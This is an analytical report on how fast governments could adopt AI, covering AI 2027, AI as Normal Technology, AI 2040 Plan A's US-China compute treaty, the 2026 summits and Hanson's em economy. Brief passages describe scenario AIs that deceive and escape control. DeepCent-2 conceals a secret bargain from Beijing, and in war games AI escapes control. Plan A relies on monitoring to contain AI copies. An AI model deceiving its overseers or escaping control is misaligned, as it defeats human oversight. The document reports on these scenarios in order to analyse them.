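The first increases in AI speed save the most time. AI that works five times faster saves more than 14 months, but going from 50 times faster to instant saves only 11 days. At that point a minister in a hurry has little reason to buy better AI and a strong reason to shorten the waiting period, so cheap, fast AI creates political pressure to cut the remaining delays.

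These delays exist for different reasons. The law sets election dates, and moving them would usually cause a scandal. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments, often for 30 to 60 days, and then wait at least another 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Congress could shorten these periods, but a medical trial would still have to run long enough for doctors to see whether patients get better. Courts could use AI to read filings, but each side would still need time to find witnesses and prepare a reply. Trust takes time to build because people want to see how an adviser performs before they rely on it.

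By this formula, faster reviewers alone would barely speed up drug approval in AI 2027. Suppose tests in patients take seven years and the FDA's review takes ten months, its usual target for an ordinary application. If reviewers worked 50 times faster, the total would fall from 94 months to about 84, a speedup of only 1.1 times. Superintelligent bureaucrats could clear a backlog, but they could not by themselves bring newly invented cures to patients between April, when superintelligence arrives in the story, and October. Testing would also have to take less time, which might happen if the new drugs worked so well that small, short trials were convincing, or if regulators accepted simulations in place of patients.

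The work that AI can speed up can also grow. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. AI can help agencies sort comments, but it also makes convincing ones easier to write. An agency that has to answer every serious objection could have much more to do, even if its staff work faster.

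Even a government that becomes nearly four times faster can fall further behind, and 6.4 months may still be too slow. Safer-3 speeds up research on algorithms 200 times, so in theory OpenBrain could do more than a century of ordinary research before the regulation took effect, although diminishing returns would probably stop it well short of that.

### The case for slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that the fixed share is large. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes the four stages an advance goes through: researchers invent a method, companies build a product, people choose to use it, and then organizations change their procedures, structures, laws and norms to suit it. The last stage is the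 slowest, and institutions do most of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In the formula, *s* mostly determines the result, however large *k* is.

Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from decisions with serious consequences. They list about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems use statistical techniques that are decades old, partly because officials can't anticipate how a more complex model will behave. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulation slows adoption further, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the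 existing rules for high-risk AI may be onerous enough to cause "runaway bureaucracy".

The need to test policies limits how much AI could speed up government. Somebody has to try an economic policy on real people to learn whether it works, and societies rightly limit such experiments. An AI might design a better tax in an afternoon, but the effect on wages could take years to appear.

Many of the argument's examples are old, which weakens it. In the 2010s, a hospital or court that wanted to use AI had to buy a specialized system and fit it into its procedures. Since 2022, any doctor or clerk has been able to open a chatbot in a browser.

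### The reply, and what both sides accept

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful ones. There was still no good AI tool for predicting sepsis in 2025, but 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

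The project also considers only three groups of users important to its forecast: the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. The Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025. In April of that year, journalists noticed that President Trump's new tariffs matched a formula that four popular chatbots suggested when asked for a tariff policy. The government denied that AI had set the rates but wouldn't say who had.

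The tariff episode proves little, since a human could have thought of the same formula, but it suggests that AI would enter government first through decisions the president can make alone. A staffer can consult a chatbot about such a decision, and no procedure requires anyone to test the chatbot or disclose its use.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are better evidence about people than about institutions. Heavier use would not change the law, so the public would still have 60 days to comment on a draft that a clerk with a chatbot may finish in a morning.

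The AI Futures Project also responds to this, saying that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. The fixed share would then shrink as AI improved. This is possible, but it depends on politics. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against limiting state AI laws, which shows that even a rich industry with allies in the White House can fail to remove rules it dislikes.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground with AI 2027 was hard to find. Two months later, both teams signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list in Asterisk of 11 points on which they agree. Much of the list depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply.

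Until strong AGI exists, both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They expect industries to hand over tasks gradually, and when AI automates part of a process, they expect the other parts to hold up the whole, as in the formula. If companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, both teams agree that things would not be normal at all. They also agree that current AIs should not control government decisions. The AI 2027 team adds in a footnote that handing over important decisions might make sense later, once someone has rigorously shown the AIs to be safe.

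The largest disagreement is about capabilities. The AI 2027 team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, after AI takes over the research at AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it will need long experience of the real world. They expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

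A smaller disagreement concerns institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions limit how capable AI can become, since an AI can learn to do a civil servant's job only if a ministry lets it try. The AI 2027 team thinks a company could develop the ability first and overcome the ministry's resistance afterward. How fast government could change depends on whether AI can develop the ability before ministries let it try.

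One of the shared forecasts already looks wrong. Both teams thought that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by August 2026 it was solving important open problems in mathematics. This is a reason to give less weight to the slower view of capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast a ministry can reorganize itself.

### What happened when governments used AI

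Measured gains in government offices have been modest. In late 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. Britain's Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence in its own trial that the saved time made staff more productive. People who used Copilot to analyze spreadsheets were slower than their colleagues and did worse work.

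Both trials used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what AI could do for an office now. But they do show why half of the government employees in a survey can use AI often without government getting any faster.

In June 2025, the FDA introduced an assistant called Elsa, a real version of the drug reviewers in AI 2027. One FDA official said it let him do in minutes some review tasks that used to take three days. A month later, CNN reported complaints from employees that Elsa invented studies. If reviewers have to look up every citation, checking becomes another slow step and they lose much of the time saved. More accurate models would shorten the checking, but an agency would first need evidence that it could safely check less.

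The most ambitious plan was to delete rules. In July 2025, the Washington Post obtained a presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office President Trump set up. It proposed using an AI tool, with some staff feedback, to mark roughly 100,000 federal rules for removal. According to the presentation, the tool had already made decisions on more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. An employee at the housing department told the newspaper that the tool had made several errors and misread the law.

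In *The Week in AI Governance*, the blogger thezvi objected that the plan to use AI to choose regulations for repeal treated every rule not required by statute as worth cutting. A safety rule can be good even if no statute requires it. Repealing a regulation also normally takes the same notice and comment process as making one. An AI can choose 100,000 rules in a few weeks, but agencies would then have to defend each repeal to the public and often in court.

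Military and intelligence agencies may move faster, since they face fewer public procedures. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that told them to speed up their adoption of AI and replaced one from the Biden administration, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the memorandum, together with an executive order on AI security from the same week, as a sign of a more cautious approach to the technology. A government can want both faster adoption of AI and more control over it. It is hard to tell from outside how much of these agencies' work AI has taken over, because much of that work is secret.

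### Forecasters that voters might believe

The government in AI 2040 has more time, but it needs voters and politicians to support unusually bold policies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) attributes this support to AI "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people who are exceptionally good at predicting events. Voters, politicians and journalists would consult many AI advisers. If trustworthy advisers said convincingly that a policy would go well and that the alternative was mass poverty or worse, voters and politicians would be confident enough to act. Humans would still make everyday policy.

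AI forecasts are already fast and cheap. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. A team of human experts might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars.

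The forecasting website Metaculus has the best record of these systems' accuracy. It scores the ten best bots, as a team, against a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
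| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but Metaculus explains that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The summer gap was tiny. Wilson (2026) calculated in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that luck alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally good teams about 94% of the time. The best individual humans still have a small edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

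The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result, although its human forecasts date from 2024 and the institute had to estimate how well people would do now. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) also thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters, though he works with Preseen. A year earlier, he had written that it couldn't compete with them. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. On August 20, with the contest still under way, a bot was leading, and de Neufville counted AI systems in five of the top ten places.

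Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because many events are unpredictable and good forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. A tie between bots and human forecasters is consistent with that prediction. Their view of human abilities will look right if the bots stay level for the next two years rather than pulling far ahead.

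Even a clear victory would only partly support AI 2040's hope. Metaculus can score forecasts of how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. But a legislator needs to know what will happen if a bill passes and what will happen if it fails, and only one of those futures will occur, so nobody can fully grade the answer. A good record on car deliveries is some reason to trust an adviser on a new tax, but not a strong one. And a record of predicting effects that take ten years to appear would take at least ten years to build.

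People may also reject advice they dislike. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centers, and they gave estimates of 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty, and AI 2040 depends on one. He decided that the systems aren't good at this kind of question, but admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his worldview. He may be right about that kind of question, but if an enthusiast reacts this way, a senator facing an election probably will too. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly wrote that politicians "follow a different rationality" and that superintelligence still sounds absurd to most candidates.

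An early start would help. Forethought, a research group, expects in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that building such tools will eventually stop being the hard part. Its *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* therefore recommends showing governments and AI companies as soon as possible what AI advice can do. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, now publishes AI forecasts with their reasoning beside human experts' forecasts, as in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), so readers can check later who was right. This is a sensible way to earn trust, but it can only work as fast as the predicted events occur.

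### What the delays are for

AI could end some government delays without weakening anyone's rights. When a disability claim waits four months for someone to open the file, the delay hurts the applicant and helps no one. A comment period, by contrast, gives a farmer or a small company time to find out how a rule would affect them and to object before it takes effect.

Speeding up only one side of a process can do harm, as it did in Australia. From 2016, the country's welfare agency used software to look for people it had overpaid. Officials had previously checked suspicious cases by hand and sent about 20,000 notices a year, while the new system, later known as Robodebt, sent about 20,000 a week. It often spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, which made people with irregular work appear to owe money, and left them to prove that they didn't. The government unlawfully demanded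 money from more than 400,000 people before it gave up the method in late 2019.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a modern AI would probably have calculated the debts better. The damage lasted three years, though, mainly because the automated system sent out demands much faster than complaints and lawsuits could proceed. The officials who used to review each file were slow, but they were also the people most likely to notice that a debt made no sense.

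In a slide presentation also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan asks whether a government's legitimacy comes from its procedures or its competence. People should welcome any AI that produces good results quickly if competence is enough, but if procedures matter in themselves, people accept decisions they dislike partly because they had a chance to oppose them. In AI 2027, competence is enough. When the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, the vice president answers that Congress would be "much too slow". The public mostly accepts this, and he wins easily.

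AI could also help people object to proposed rules faster. If it could explain a 500-page rule to everyone affected and help each of them write a reply the same day, a shorter comment period might be fair, but only if critics had AI as good as the government's. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee faces a small version of this problem when candidates want Safer-3's help in the election. It gives both major parties the same access, partly from idealism and partly because members fear a whistleblower.

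Governments can also act first and hear objections afterward. American agencies may already skip the usual notice when they have good cause, such as an emergency, and a legislature could make such rules expire unless it renewed them. This is a reasonable way to restrict a dangerous model for 90 days, but a poor way to make an irreversible decision. The peace treaty in AI 2027 is close to irreversible. DeepCent-2, the scenario's Chinese AI, tells Beijing about the treaty but conceals the bargain behind it. Both governments then start installing chips that can run only an AI built to put the treaty above any later human order.

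## How a treaty could hold AI back while society changes

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China sign a treaty only after superintelligent AIs exist to negotiate it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the same group, moves the agreement to 2029, when humans can still write the terms. In *Plan A*, society keeps pace with AI partly because governments slow AI down.

Because the plan is a recommendation, the AI Futures Project wrote it so that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the plan at length in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in late July 2026. He and his co-authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that something like the plan will happen.

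### From alarm to superintelligence

In the late 2020s, several shocks, such as the release of Mythos, convince the US government that it is losing control of events. Analysts keep warning that China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone. AI is the main issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 the US and China agree to regulate it together.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a treaty in which two governments begin by declaring how much compute they have and stopping all new training runs. Existing AIs keep serving customers while the talks continue. In the early 2030s training resumes under a shared ceiling on how capable an AI may be, which the two governments raise together. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still build the models, but they have to publish their research and let outsiders see what happens in their training data centers. The companies keep the weights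 and their customers' conversations private. Other countries join in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling on AI capability when AI matches the top human experts in nearly every profession. Companies can still make more copies of these AIs, and billions of copies work on making smarter AI safe. Guarded data centers, monitoring and constant testing keep them under control. Around 2040, the governments trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over the most dangerous powers, including nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows that year, whereas without the deal it would have arrived in 2030.

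The ceiling helps slow-moving institutions in a way that faster paperwork can't. In AI 2027, AI may be unrecognizable by the time a law passes. Under a fixed ceiling, a legislature can take two years to pass a law and still be regulating much the same AI.

### Counting the chips

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten describes three steps:

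1. **New chips.** Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the US, China or places that depend on one of them. The two governments tell the factories to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.
2. **Existing chips.** Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a city, which are hard to hide. Inspectors trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5%.
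3. **Inspection.** The chips go to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can see what the other is computing. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet and would take a year or two to develop.

Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data center. That is very little for an industry that has already raised more than $1 trillion.

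The plan assumes that China hides the missing 1.5% of its chips and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. One branch of the scenario describes such a project, which has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in 2024. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million by early 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the secret project has about 0.5% as much compute as everyone else's research. The scenario's estimate is that the project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

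The 98.5% figure is an estimate about an industry that will look different by 2029. If inspectors found only 95%, the secret project could be more than three times as large. Open research is another problem, because the people running a secret project can read everything that honest laboratories publish. The proposed solution is to get most improvements from bigger training runs, which a project with few chips can't copy. That seems sound until someone publishes a method for training a leading model on a small cluster, and inspectors can't prevent someone from discovering one.

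### Why the deal has a limited life

The authors don't expect the treaty to last, so they try to get what they need from it in about ten years.

People who doubt that an AI treaty would last point mainly to the history of arms control. The US and the Soviet Union signed START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991. Its successor, New START, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Iran and six other countries reached a nuclear deal in July 2015, but Trump took the US out in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying.

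Neither agreement ended because inspectors had failed to count something. Plan A devotes a great deal of work to verification, but even excellent verification would not have saved the Iran deal from an American election. The deal Plan A proposes would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, which made it easier to conclude but also easier for his successor to abandon. A formal treaty on AI would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

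The deal also becomes harder to enforce over time. Suppose the compute needed to train a dangerous model halves every year. After ten years it has fallen by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, so a job that once took a million chips takes about 1,000. Inspectors can find a million chips but would probably miss 1,000 in a university basement.

If the deal collapsed late, the race would resume with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much compute as before. The plan therefore requires both countries to destroy whatever they have built since signing if the deal collapses. To make this credible, America builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could quickly seize them. Each country would rather destroy its own machines than let the other take them. This arrangement, called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", is the least convincing part of the plan,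 because two great powers would have to put their most valuable property within reach of an enemy's army and stay calm when that army moves.

Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, accepts that building all these data centers makes sense only if the destruction and the inspections are reliable and speed has large benefits. People who doubt any of this may prefer a plain halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one, also led by the US and China and based on tracking chips. It would limit the size of training runs and restrict the dangerous research that Plan A would publish. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for a halt but thinks it could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, with AI no safer than when the halt began.

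### A slowdown with 70% growth

Plan A slows down AI but hardly slows down the economy. A footnote in the scenario has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average yearly factor of

200^(1/10) ≈ 1.70

or 70% growth a year. The economy doubles about every 16 months. At today's doubling time of 20 years, the same growth would take about 150 years.

The growth comes from copying AIs once they can do an expert's job. The supply of experts then grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, which Kokotajlo puts at one or two doublings a year. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the scenario has 60 million AI agents by 2033, running nonstop at 20 times human speed. That is like 1.2 billion people who never stop working, or about 5 billion people working 40 hours a week, more than the world's workforce today. These agents can do only desk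 jobs until there are enough robots, so the forecast depends on the same mines, power stations and factories as the robot economy in AI 2027.

Governments in the scenario find this growth alarming and limit it to about one doubling a year. They issue companies a fixed number of tradable permits for compute and robots. They also keep the fastest growth inside special economic zones that all sides can inspect. Otherwise, a small difference in growth rates could upset the balance of power. If America grew 150% a year and China 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine, in ten years.

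In Plan A, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, compared with about 60% of adults today. Employment falls by about five percentage points a year, and there are no other jobs to go to. Farming's share of American workers fell much more slowly, from about 41% in 1900 to 4% in 1970, or roughly half a point a year, and most people who left the land found other jobs.

Kokotajlo expects the period to be "very bewildering and scary", with today's political factions destroyed and rebuilt around new disputes. He also thinks society would change much more slowly than the speed of the AIs suggests, because people would still think at their usual pace, even with very fast advisers.

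If the public became too frightened, governments could extend the pause. That would stop AI from becoming more capable, but it wouldn't save jobs, because AI would already be able to do nearly all of them. To save jobs, governments would have to issue fewer permits for chips and robots. But by the mid-2030s, most households would live on the money from those permits, so they would probably want the industry to grow.

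### The citizen's dividend

The American government pays most of the permit fees to its citizens as a dividend. Two accounts of the scenario give different amounts, perhaps because they adjust differently for falling prices.

| Year | Dividend according to Astral Codex Ten | Dividend according to Benzinga |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | | $45,000 |
| 2033 | $25,000 | |
| 2035 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
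| 2040 | | $10 million |

In both accounts, the dividend at first grows much faster than the economy, rising 64-fold in two years in the first and about 22-fold in three years in the second. This can happen because the government ties the dividend to compute, which starts as a small part of the economy. Suppose compute makes up 2% of an economy and triples every year, while everything else grows by 5%. After three years there is 27 times as much compute, but total output has risen by only 67%. Tripling is realistic, since Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that American compute capacity grew by more than 200% a year in 2024 and 2025.

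The difference has to disappear once compute is most of the economy. Benzinga's figures fit this, because the dividend grows about 58% a year from 2035 to 2040, slightly less than the average for output. But annual tripling can explain only part of the steeper rise, since it would multiply the dividend by nine in two years. The rest of the 64-fold increase would have to come from higher fees per chip or falling prices.

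The higher figure for 2035 also looks too large. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $430 trillion a year. If American output, now about $31 trillion, grew 70% a year for five years, it would reach about $440 trillion, and the dividend would take nearly all of it. A dividend of $1 million would take about 60%, which is still very large but possible. America could afford more if it grew faster than the rest of the world.

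The plan also sends money abroad. About 4 billion adults outside the US and China would each receive $1,200 a year at first, rising to $10,000 by 2035. The first payments would total $4.8 trillion a year, nearly 70 times what the US spent on foreign aid in 2023. An American would still receive 100 times as much as a Nigerian.

Actual proposals in 2026 were much smaller. In April, OpenAI published a 13-page plan for a national fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would give every American a share of the growth from AI. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) reports that the plan would also shift taxes from payrolls to capital gains and test four-day weeks at full pay. Benzinga mentions a report that OpenAI was offering the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, enough for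 a single payment of about $185 to each adult. Even Plan A's lower starting figure of $25,000 would cost nearly $7 trillion a year, about as much as the whole federal budget.

Alaska already pays a dividend of this kind. The state set up a fund for its oil revenue in 1976 and sent each resident $1,000 in 1982. The payments are very popular, but in 2016 the governor cut them by about half to help close a budget gap, and politicians have fought over the amount ever since. Most Alaskans still had wages to live on after the cut, whereas hardly anyone in Plan A would.

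### Who would have to agree

American leaders would first have to believe that superintelligence is near. In April 2026, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of its yearly economic report, acknowledged that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but left AGI "generally outside the scope" of its analysis. Kokotajlo is encouraged by how quickly the same administration intervened over Claude Fable 5 after years of opposing regulation. He is less encouraged by the war games his group has run, which now number about 100. The players fairly often agree to shut down AI worldwide, but usually after a superintelligent AI has escaped control.

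*AI 2040* argues that China would accept the treaty because it is losing the AI race. In the scenario, America has better AI and far more compute in 2029, so an enforced tie is an improvement for Beijing. America gives up its lead in algorithms by publishing its research but keeps its lead in compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the terms most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. He argues that if the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment.

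Kokotajlo says the two sides could trade concessions until both were satisfied. That works only if some terms would satisfy both, which depends largely on how much they fear AI itself. If both governments thought an uncontrolled AI was more dangerous than the other country, either could accept a poor bargain. There is little sign that China's government thinks so. Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want AI mainly as a practical tool (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). A government that isn't racing toward superintelligence would lose little by promising not to build it, but it also has little reason to let American inspectors into its data centers.

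Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order, and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. For example, he suggests making companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. Congress could require this without China's consent, though members would have to vote for it while political rivals accused them of helping Beijing.

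The authors also expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would have to publish the secrets that make them valuable. Investors might have a legal claim too, because the US Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about pesticide data that the Constitution's protection of property can cover trade secrets.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a government this alarmed would leave the companies in private hands. A candidate who promised to seize them would have a simpler message than one who promised joint inspections with China. The AI Futures Project keeps the companies private because it wants many developers in many countries, so that no president or chief executive controls all the best AIs. That's a good reason for someone designing a system, but it might appeal less to a president who had just won an election on AI. Private ownership may also differ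 less from a government takeover than it sounds, because a company that needs a license for its chips, publishes its methods and can't exceed a government's ceiling is private mainly in that its shareholders receive the profits.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. On September 20, a few days before the Washington meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out export controls on chips. The talks were part of the regular trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry said this was the first time those negotiations had included a dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first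 dialogue on AI* (2026).

The presidents then approved the alert channel and, according to the White House, agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They signed no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

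In Shenzhen on November 19, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and talked about superintelligence without going into what it means (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

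The US had also tightened its limits on chip sales to China just before the meeting. Plan A depends on the two governments controlling the chip supply together, and in 2026 they fought over chips more than anything else. An alert channel requires much less of them, because each can use it and keep racing.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline within ten months, but they didn't sign their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons until 1972. START took nine years to negotiate. The Iran deal took 20 months after an interim agreement. At that pace, a president who started negotiating a treaty on taking office in January 2029 would finish in September 2030, about when superintelligence arrives in the scenario if nobody stops it.

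Plan A stops new training runs before the two sides have settled the rest of the treaty, much as the 2013 interim agreement froze parts of Iran's nuclear program while talks went on. But the Iran talks could rely on an inspection agency that had existed since 1957. Nobody has yet built the equipment to check that a data center is only serving customers. If it takes two years to develop, engineers would have to start in early 2027 to have it ready when the president who needs it takes office in early 2029.

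## How copied minds would speed up a whole society

Daniel Kokotajlo expects society to change more slowly than AI, partly because people will still think at their usual pace. That limit disappears if the people are software. *The Age of Em* (Robin Hanson, 2016) describes a society of human minds copied into software, called emulations or ems. A typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, and the em economy doubles about every month. Hanson mostly applies standard economics, physics and sociology to this one unusual premise.

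### From one brain to a million workers

Hanson compares emulating a brain to running an old program on a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, without understanding how the old program works. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he explains that doing the same for a brain would require cheap computers, detailed brain scans and a good model of how each kind of brain cell handles signals. The resulting emulation, or em, would have the memories and habits of the person scanned, even if nobody understood how the brain produced them.

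The last of these technologies to arrive determines how suddenly the em economy begins. If computers come last, ems get cheaper year by year and many people see them coming. If the cell models come last, the scans and computers are already available, and the change could surprise most people.

Hanson predicted that ems would arrive within roughly a century. According to Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review*, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures where his assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of all futures.

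Once an em (an emulated human mind) has learned a job, an employer can copy it a million times. Each copy starts with the same memories and skills, then changes with its own experiences. An em can also run faster or slower, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed, so the hardware that runs one em at 1,000 times human speed could instead run about 1,000 ems at human speed.

### How ems would live

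Cheap copying drives down wages. If the hardware for an em lawyer costs $1 an hour and clients pay $50, anyone who owns a suitable copy can make money by adding another. Owners keep adding copies until the price of legal work falls close to $1 an hour. This requires competition, since a single brilliant lawyer could refuse to make more copies and hold out for higher pay. Hanson thinks 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs would be enough to bring almost all wages within about four times the cost of the hardware.

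Such ems are poor, but they don't go hungry or get sick, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. They might work 12 hours of each day they experience. Most descend from a few hundred exceptionally productive humans, or at most about a thousand. All the copies of one person form a clan with one name, such as "John", and Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* mentions clans of billions or even trillions.

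Short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires when it finishes its task. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though the original learns nothing from the work. Hanson expects ems to think of a spur's ending as something they chose not to remember, not as a death. Employers also copy whole teams whose members already work well together. In the largest job markets, teammates begin together, socialize mostly with one another and retire together.

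These arrangements would change other institutions:

- **Family.** Ems don't need sex to reproduce, and em children are rare. Clans take over much of the family's role because an em trusts its copies more than people trust their relatives.
- **Law.** A court could consult an archived copy of a suspect to find out what the suspect knew or intended. A police spur could read private files, report only crimes and then end.
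- **Politics.** One em, one vote works badly when a candidate can copy supporters the night before an election. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, which would require intrusive monitoring.

Most ems live in a few hot, crowded cities of computers, where cooling pipes fill about half the space. Distance matters because signal delays feel longer to a faster mind. A signal takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometers and back. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, that feels like a tenth of a second, about the longest delay that still allows natural conversation.

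### Why the economy grows so fast

Economists often assume that doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter. Doubling the workers as well doubles output, but raising a human worker takes about 20 years. An em worker is a computer with a file on it, so factories can make workers as fast as they make machines. Growth then depends mainly on how quickly factories can produce more hardware, including more factories.

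Hanson thinks that speeding up ems would not by itself make the economy grow much faster, because fast ems use proportionally more hardware.

He bases one estimate of the doubling time on 3D printers. A machine built by 2011 could print about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in

3 + 30 = 33 days

or about five weeks. The robot economy in AI 2027 takes about a year to double, so even this slower case is about 11 times as fast. Hanson uses one month for the rest of the book.

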